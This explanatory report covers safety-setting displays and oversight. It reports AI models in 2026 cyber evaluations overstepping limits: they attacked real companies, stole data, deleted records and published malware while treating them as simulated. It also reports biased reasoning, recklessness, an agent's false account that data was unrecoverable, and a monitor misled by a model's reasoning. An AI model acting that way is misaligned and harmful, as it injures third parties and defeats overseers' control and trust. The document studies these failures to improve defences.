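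The agent itself may also change permission settings. Claude Code protects its own settings files, and by default its auto-mode classifier blocks the agent from typing into the program's terminal window to operate its menus. An agent that could operate those menus could relax its own limits. A permission display should therefore record who or what made each change and signal any change the supervisor did not make.

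### Emergency braking in the Tempe crash

Vehicle makers faced the same problem earlier. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo under computer control, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to intervene. The system was not designed to alert her. According to the more precise final report of November 2019, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed any response for one second to filter out false alarms. It then sounded an alert with 0.2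 seconds left, enough time for a car at 40 miles an hour (64 km/h) to travel about three and a half metres. Volvo's own automatic braking was also off, as it always was when Uber's system controlled the car.

A lamp reading "emergency braking off" might not have saved Herzberg, because the operator was looking at her phone, and the board named that distraction as the probable cause. The lamp could still have reminded operators on every drive that only they could brake in an emergency. Comparing the intended setting with the actual one would have found no fault, because Uber had chosen to turn emergency braking off. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its own braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, so leaving that independent system on would have done far more than a lamp showing that it was off.

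### What UN rules require vehicles to show

The United Nations' vehicle regulations now cover several of these points in the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them, so they would not have bound Uber in Arizona.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on motorway-like roads and the driver need not watch the road continuously. The car must indicate failures and show when the system is active, using a signal the driver can notice in peripheral vision. When the driver needs to take over, the car must add a sound or vibration to the visual signal. The system must also perform emergency manoeuvres itself, so a manufacturer could not leave emergency braking to the person in the driver's seat, as Uber did.

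Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The vehicle must show whether the assistance is active or on standby, and must warn drivers who stop paying attention. Here "active" means that the driver still has to supervise, whereas under Regulation No. 157 it means that the car is driving. A car that offers both kinds of system needs a clearly different indication for each.

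Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, comes closest to the setting in the Tempe crash. If the driver switches the function off, a warning light must stay on, and the function must turn back on automatically the next time the vehicle starts. The driver can therefore see that emergency braking is off, and if they forget to restore it, it stays off only until the next start. A coding agent could follow the same rule by starting every new session in a mode with checks, whatever mode the last session ended in.

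### Anthropic's controls on weaker safeguards

AI developers have to manage this internally, because some of their staff legitimately run models with safeguards removed. In August 2026 Anthropic was building controls against accidental use of weaker safeguards into its internal inference service, which runs models for its employees. The controls are meant to preserve protections including automated review of agents' actions and a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment.

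The controls were unfinished at the time, and Anthropic did not describe their design. Placing them on the inference service is sensible because every agent has to go through it, whichever program the employee uses to start the agent, while a status bar covers only the program that displays it.

Accidental use of the weaker version is hard to identify because a request alone doesn't show whether the researcher chose that version or inherited it from an old script. The service could use an interlock with a managed bypass, refusing these requests unless the researcher takes a deliberate step, such as naming the experiment and an end time. The researcher would still need a display for as long as the exception lasted, since people carry on with other work in the same window.

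### Device state in the Model Hardware Standard

Agents have also begun to operate laboratory instruments and robot arms. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a limited preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which it developed with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia research campus. The standard defines a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the standard works with any company's AI models.

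Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a driver with simple commands for reading from a device, such as "get temperature", and writing to it, such as "set temperature". The driver also generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits "will be enforced". This gives an agent the device's state and limits in a standard format, which many laboratories now lack.

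The announcement describes no requirement that people have a display or that an agent read a setting back after writing it. One early user, Zihao Song at the University of Washington, built his own dashboard to monitor his instruments remotely. The trade publication eSecurity Planet raised questions about permissions and monitoring in *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026). Anthropic intends to publish safety guidance when it releases the standard openly, so these points may change.

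How far a supervisor can trust what the driver reports depends on where its readings and limits come from. If an agent sets an incubator to 37°C, a read command might return the temperature at a sensor or just the target the agent set. A display should label which it shows. Limits can come from users, who describe their equipment to the driver in ordinary language or let an agent interview them about it. Suppose somebody records a maximum of 42°C for an incubator whose own controller allows 60°C. Unless the driver refuses higher values, an agent can still exceed that maximum, however the file words it. Someone can test this by requesting 43°C while the incubator is empty and checking that the command fails.

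Supervisors also need to see when an agent has handed the work to a script. The standard lets an agent chain commands into a script that runs without the model reasoning at each step. During tests, Claude adjusted a laser by trial and error, then wrote such a script to align it in one go. Once a script is running, instructions in the conversation no longer affect it, so only the limits in the script, the driver and the device apply. The display should name the running script, show which devices it controls, and let the supervisor stop it without going through the agent.

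## Verifying that an AI test environment is isolated

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can break into computer systems to learn what safeguards it needs. They usually run these cyber evaluations in a sandbox without internet access, and they remove the classifiers that would block an attack. The network setting then prevents the model from attacking real systems.

### The incidents that Anthropic disclosed

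On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cyber evaluations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

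On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing the records of 141,006 of its own runs two days later. It found suspicious runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April. Four of the runs had hit the same organisation. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two at first, and neither had detected the intrusion.

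On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its text allowance |
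| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

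Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody at either company knew there was anything to stop, so nobody stepped in.

The Mythos 5 run could have done more damage. Its software was on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, for less than an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

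Two other settings contributed to the incidents. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software stopped the exit command from working. The research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. Both models then looked elsewhere.

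### Other developers' models in the same environments

Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet from Irregular's environments and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so OpenAI's model exploited a real website. Opus 4.7 had made the same mistake with a company whose name nearly matched its target's. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, reported that Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and was investigating.

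Irregular attributed all these cases to the same configuration problem and stressed that no model had broken out of a closed sandbox. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported complaints that Irregular's own account, published in August, omitted the total number of incidents. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also criticized the AI developers. He told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that many people in his field would find the lapse "sloppy", since security firms have to make sure their sandboxes work.

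In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that the company corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). But the early Opus 4.6 and the research model used the same way out months apart, so nearly all of the exposure came before anyone noticed the error.

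### How the false statement misled the models

Anthropic's staff believed that the environments were isolated and stated this as fact in the prompts. Nobody had compared the intended setting with the actual one, so the models were relying on the same belief as the staff.

Anthropic had told the models that they could not reach real websites, so when a model came across one, the site seemed to be part of the exercise. A realistic appearance could not show that the site was real, because designers make these exercises realistic on purpose. Mythos 5 even took the date on the systems, which was correctly in 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica.

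Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, partly because the exercise network could reach it. The model therefore treated a result of the wrong setting as evidence that the attack was allowed. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the instructions did not contradict this assumption.

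Anthropic later reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with small changes. The model acted against the real company in about 69 percent of the unmodified reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old lowered the rate only to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered it to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof unsurprisingly had little effect, but it had no clear limit on what it was permitted to do.

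By contrast, hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it was, but did not make it stop. A single line stating outright that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route in every rerun, but in 22 percent of reruns it searched for a simulated place to publish instead. If an evaluation needs internet access, evaluators should therefore state this plainly in the prompt rather than leave the model to infer it from hints.

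### Operational failure and alignment failure

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what the developers want. The company reasoned that its models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems were simulated.

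Six weeks later Anthropic revised this view, saying it had also found two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said they believed. Replit's agent had also given an unreliable account when it wrongly told its user that his data was unrecoverable.

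The company was most concerned about Mythos 5. When the company showed separate copies of the model each output from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies saw no earlier context, including the false statement about internet access, which could explain part of the gap.

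In another measurement, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15 percent. The prompt was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the drop.

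The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, so checking the network setting could have prevented them despite the models' faults. But those faults could still do harm in an environment where some other setting is wrong.

An outside review matters because Anthropic was investigating its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

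As of early November 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents. Its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the risk report. Its November study of how fast AI research is moving at Anthropic is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR has also checked its own evaluations, and said in August, after an initial scan, that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

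### Why reviewing results is a weak check

Anthropic's earlier reviews had usually covered only a sample of transcripts. If reviewers had read a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including any of the six runs that Anthropic first reported would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 39 percent of the runs, or some 55,000. They would also have had to recognise that the target was real, which the models themselves often failed to do.

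Checking the setting is easier than reviewing results because a setting can be wrong in many runs and cause harm in only a few. Suppose the network path was open in 300 of the runs. Testing the connection in a random 1 percent of all the runs would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one open path (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), even if the model in that run never used it. In addition, a review of results can find an attack only after it has happened.

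Even Anthropic's full review missed an incident. The AI agent that the company used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set from environments that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If each run had included a record of its network test, staff could have started with the runs that failed it.

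An automated reviewer can also repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. As on the Cambrian line, the check and the system it was checking shared a cause of failure.

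Removing a model's reasoning from the monitor's input does not always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning, possibly because the actions alone did not make the harm clear. A connection test doesn't depend on what a model writes about its environment.

### The measures of August 2026

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The problem extended beyond Irregular. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

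The company paused external cyber evaluations and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has since resumed the evaluations and says it follows the same practices.

**The sandbox should block internet access by default.** It should permit only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, so that a run stays isolated even if someone forgets to configure anything else. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Semafor reported that Irregular went further and cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

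Before every evaluation, evaluators should confirm that the configuration is correct, then have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should run this test without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it escapes. They should also make sure the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another route when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

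A prompt should state a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone opens the network by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact becomes false. The prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions.

The experiments with Opus 4.7 support this change, but an instruction can lose its effect during a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before a harmful step by Mythos 5, the model stopped in 90 percent of reruns. When the reminder came three turns before the step, the model stopped in only 40 percent. These reminders came after the model had already started to go wrong, so an instruction at the beginning might work better, but the model would still have taken hundreds of actions between reading the instruction and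 needing it.

A monitor configured with the scope of the exercise should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, end any run that goes outside that scope, and alert a person. Anthropic's version blocks suspicious actions before they take effect.

The blocking matters because the time available to respond to an alert varies so much. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its software at about action 1,400, so a person would probably have had time to respond. Opus 4.7 discovered the real company at about action 1,816 and was downloading users' addresses 25 actions later. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch a different kind of escape.

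### A connection test that can block a run

One evaluation may include thousands of runs, each in a newly created environment. Checking the configuration only before the first run could miss an error in a later environment. In the following invented example, a controller outside the sandbox tests each environment and starts the model only if it passes.

1. The controller creates the environment exactly as the run will use it, but does not start the model.
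2. A short program on every machine inside tries to reach a test server on the internet that the evaluators own. It tries the server's name and its numeric address, through every gateway and with every credential that the exercise contains.
3. The same program runs on a control machine that has internet access. If the control machine cannot connect either, the test server may be down, and a "blocked" result from inside the sandbox proves nothing.
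4. The controller compares the programs' reports with the test server's own log. A request that reached the server shows that the path is open, even if the reply never got back.
5. The run can start only if the control machine has connected and every machine inside has reported "blocked" within the last two minutes.

The operators might then see this:

| Machine | Expected result | Actual result | Age |
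|---|---|---|---|
| Control machine | Connected | Connected | 44 seconds |
| Model's workstation | Blocked | Blocked | 42 seconds |
| Target server | Blocked | **Connected** | 41 seconds |
| Gateway | Blocked | **Unknown** | No report |

The message above the table would read: "Run blocked. This environment should have no internet access, but the target server can reach the internet. The gateway has not reported." The controller treats a missing report as a failure, so the run stays blocked if a test program crashes.

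The test has to cover every machine because the open path did not always start at the model's own workstation. The research model reached the internet by sending its traffic through the target machines, so a test from its workstation might have passed. Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the exercise. The supervised escape attempt is still worth making because a fixed program can try only the routes that its author thought of. If the attempt finds another route, the evaluators can add it to the program.

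A result from before the start would be 34 hours old by the end of the longest of these runs. The controller should therefore repeat the test during the run, for example every five minutes, and whenever a machine restarts. It should suspend the model if any machine connects or fails to report. Thirty seconds of testing delays a ten-hour run by less than 0.1 percent.

The same procedure can check the two other settings that failed. In a trial run, the controller can issue the exit command and confirm that the run ends. It can also compare each target's shutdown time with the latest time the run could finish. An evaluator who wants to start a run despite a failed test should have to give a reason and an end time, as for any other bypass.

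A connection test can only find an open path that nobody intended. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an environment that was meant to be closed. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test where it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

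## Testing whether a configuration display works

Anyone accepting or auditing a configuration display needs to know whether it shows the setting in force and whether operators act on what they see. They should first check that the display shows the correct setting, because operators cannot notice an error that it doesn't show.

### Testing the signal

Before starting, the tester writes down what the display should show after each change and how many seconds the update may take. Otherwise, the tester can easily accept a slow or vague response after seeing it.

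| What the tester does | What the display should do | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the setting at the component itself | Show the new value beside the expected one | The display repeats the last command |
| Sends a command while the component cannot respond | Keep showing the old value | The same fault, as at Three Mile Island |
| Stops the program that reads the setting but leaves the network running | Change to "unknown" | The system monitors only the link |
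| Restarts each component on the path, then all of them together | Show "unknown" until a fresh reading arrives | An old copy survives the restart |
| Changes the setting on one of several machines | Name that machine | One entry stands for every copy |
| Changes the record of the intended value | Report a mismatch and log who made the change | An edit to the record can hide an error |

The tester should change one setting at a time and watch the whole panel. If an installer has swapped the wires of two indicators, a test that changes both settings together will still pass.

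Testers need several attempts to measure how long the display takes to show a change. If the display reads a component every 30 seconds, a change can take anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds to appear, depending on when it happens, so a single attempt could make the display seem almost instant. The slowest of ten changes made at random moments will take about 27 seconds on average, which is close to the 30-second maximum.

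The work is manageable even for a large panel. If 200 settings reach the display through ten servers, changing every setting at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Testing them all is worthwhile because wiring and labelling mistakes affect individual settings. The tester needs to stop and restart only the ten servers, the display and any other shared parts, plus one component of each type.

Changing a real protection for a test is a bypass and needs the same controls as any other bypass. The best time to do this is usually during a shutdown. Afterwards, the tester has to confirm that every setting is back at its intended value, since the test could introduce the kind of error it was meant to detect. The test must use the same versions of the equipment and software that operators use, and a change to either requires retesting whatever it could affect.

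### Testing the operators

In the second test, testers introduce wrong settings during realistic work and record what the operators do. A simulator is the safest place for this, but it needs to reproduce the normal workload, including interruptions, routine alarms and the last hours of a night shift. For a coding agent, a disposable copy of a project can serve the same purpose.

On a live system, the tester can leave the real setting unchanged and send a false reading to the display. The vendor in Anthropic's approval study did something similar when it showed testers a dangerous command that never ran. But an operator may shut down a healthy plant because of the false reading, which also hides any real error in that setting. A second person therefore has to watch the true setting throughout and be able to end the test immediately.

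Some of the errors in the test should appear during a shift and others should already be there when it begins, because an operator may notice a lamp coming on but accept one that was lit on arrival. A planned bypass that has run past its end time is also useful to include, because the operator has to recognise that a setting that was correct is now wrong.

For each error, the tester records whether the operator noticed it, how long that took, whether the operator identified the right setting, and what happened next. An operator who sees "MANUAL" but carries on as before does not pass. The time limit should be based on the harm the setting could cause, and a later response counts as a miss. Reporting only the average response time is misleading because it leaves out operators who never respond. If 27 operators respond in two minutes and three never do, the average is still two minutes.

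The tester should also count false reports, because an operator who questions every setting will catch every error but get little other work done. Interviews can show whether an operator never looked at the display or looked and misunderstood it. The tester should hold them only after the operator has finished all the trials, since earlier questions would reveal the purpose of the test.

### How many trials are enough

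If operators notice 27 of 30 introduced errors, their detection rate is 90 percent, but another 30 trials with the same people and display could easily give a different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 percent. If the true rate were 73 percent, operators would notice 27 or more errors about one time in 40, and if it were 98 percent, they would notice 27 or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore compatible with an excellent display and with one on which operators miss a quarter of the errors.

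To claim at least 95 percent detection with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs 59 trials without a miss. If the true rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of noticing 59 errors in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5 percent. With 58 trials it would be just over. "95 percent confidence" means that a display with a true rate below 95 percent would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that a display that passed has a 95 percent chance of being good.

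A good display will often fail this test. One with a true detection rate of 98 percent would pass only about 30 percent of the time. A longer test of 181 trials that allows up to four misses gives the same assurance, and the same display would pass it about 70 percent of the time. The tester must set the number of trials and the number of misses allowed beforehand, because adding trials after a miss until the score looks acceptable makes it easier for a poor display to pass.

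These calculations also assume that the trials are independent, and ten trials with one operator are not. A person who misunderstands an indicator will probably misunderstand it every time. With *m* trials per operator and a correlation *ρ* between one operator's results, *n* trials are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones. If six operators do ten trials each and the correlation is 0.2, their 60 trials are worth about 21. It is better to test more operators, and a range of settings, than to repeat one error with the same few people.

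The detection target depends on how soon other checks find the errors that operators miss, so it need not be 95 percent. In the earlier example, a protection went wrong 0.1 times a year and operators who noticed the error corrected it within 8 hours. If the protection may be missing at most 0.1 percent of the time, the average error can last no more than about 3.7 days. If only an annual test finds the errors that operators miss, they must miss fewer than 2 percent, and demonstrating 98 percent detection takes 149 trials without a miss. If a reliable monthly inspection finds those errors, operators can miss one in five, and demonstrating 80 percent detection takes only 14 trials without a miss. Adding the inspection may be much cheaper than proving that people almost never overlook the display.

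### When operators expect a test

Operators who know that errors are coming look for them, as the instructors in the vibration experiments probably did. Even if nobody announces a test, operators know after the first introduced error that more may follow.

In an invented example, 12 operators each face five errors. They notice seven of the 12 first errors and 45 of the 48 later ones. The overall detection rate is 87 percent, but the rate for the first errors, which come as a surprise, is 58 percent. The lower rate is a better guide to how operators would do on an ordinary shift. The tester should report the first trials separately, although they support only modest claims. Even if all 12 operators had noticed the first error, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 78 percent.

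Spreading the tests over months makes them less predictable. Staff should know that tests will happen during the year, but not when. Managers should not punish individuals for misses, or operators will start warning one another. Regular tests may also keep people more alert, which is a benefit, but the measured detection rate then applies only while the tests continue.

### Signs of failure in a display already in use

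An auditor can find many faults without introducing any errors, by comparing the display's history with other records and talking to the people who use it.

| Failure | Sign that an auditor can recognise |
|---|---|
| An indicator that never changes | The maintenance log lists twelve bypasses in a year, and the display's history lists none |
| A value without an age | The screen shows no time beside the value, and staff cannot tell when it last arrived |
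| An accepted standing deviation | A warning has stayed lit for weeks with no end date, and staff explain that it is always on |
| A display nobody is assigned to watch | The shift roster names no one, and staff disagree about who responds |
| Alarms that people silence by habit | Staff acknowledge warnings within a second or two, and the settings stay wrong |
| An expected value that follows the actual one | Someone edited the record of intended settings soon after a deviation appeared |
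| A test report for another version | The software version in the report differs from the one in use |

A long period without changes proves little by itself. If a setting changes at random, three times a year on average, about one year in 20 will pass with no change. The comparison with the maintenance log is much stronger evidence because it shows that the setting changed and the indicator did not.

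If a setting continues to deviate from its approved value, either someone needs to correct it or the people responsible need to approve the new value and record their reasons. Leaving the warning lit can hide a second fault that lights the same lamp.

To check who watches the display, the auditor can ask several people separately what would happen if a warning appeared at three in the morning, then look up the last ten warnings and see who responded. Knight Capital would have failed this check on the first morning because its staff left 97 e-mails unread.

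### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit assessment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the areas covered, along with AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary coding agent would usually not be high-risk. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some automated decisions, but less specifically, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

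The main duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates apply whether or not the technical standards are ready. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some older systems may never have to comply.

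Four articles are relevant to configuration displays. Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. Switching off a safety classifier could reasonably count as such an event, but the article doesn't name it, and a log helps catch a wrong setting only if someone reads it.

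Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to give deployers instructions covering each system's capabilities, limits and oversight measures. Deployers can look up what a setting ought to be in these instructions, but not what it is now.

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring a display. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

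The phrase "effectively overseen" in this article seems to require that overseers know whether a system's protections are on, because nobody can properly monitor the system without knowing this. The article still leaves room for a provider to argue that a screen showing the system's outputs is enough, because anomalies and unexpected performance are both system behavior. However, a hidden error produces neither, so overseers could miss it on such a screen. An auditor can apply the operator test by switching off a safeguard in a test copy and checking whether the assigned overseers find out.

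The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. None of these duties exposes a hidden error, and six months can be too short. Anthropic's staff found the January 2026 intrusion in August, when logs kept for only the minimum period would already have been gone.

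### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are writing the technical detail for the EU AI Act's requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The standard's treatment of settings may therefore matter more to a designer than the Act's general wording.

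DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has headings for reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and moving a system to a safe state.

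These headings fit the tests described here well. Testers can score operators against a required reaction time, and a test for automation bias could include a display that shows the wrong settings. No heading mentions a display of settings, but the clauses on continuous monitoring could still require one, and the text may change before adoption. A single requirement to show whether each safeguard is active, and how old that reading is, would settle most of the uncertainty in Article 14.

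### The guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI in the systems that run power stations, water treatment and other infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2025) lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of adding AI. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

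The agencies ask owners to inventory AI components and everything that relies on them, log the components' inputs and outputs, and maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour. A known good state is close to a record of intended settings, but the agencies intend it to show when a system needs maintenance or restoration from a backup. They do not ask owners to compare it continuously with the current settings.

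The guidance recommends real-time dashboards in its example of an AI system that predicts equipment failures, ideally built into the screens operators already use. These dashboards track the AI's performance and detect anomalies, so they would show a sudden jump in predicted downtime but could miss a disabled alarm threshold. The guidance also tells owners to learn how often the system gives false warnings compared with real ones, which is equally good advice for a configuration display.

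Like the AI Act, the voluntary guidance calls for the ability to monitor and intervene but not for a live display of settings. The American nuclear rule on bypasses and the UN rule on emergency braking are more specific, because each requires that people be able to see when a particular protection is disabled. Buyers of AI systems can get the same precision through a contract. The agencies already advise owners to negotiate for explicit details of a product's AI features and for control over when those features are on. An owner could also require the product to report the setting in force for each safeguard and the time of the reading, and could make payment depend on passing the signal test.
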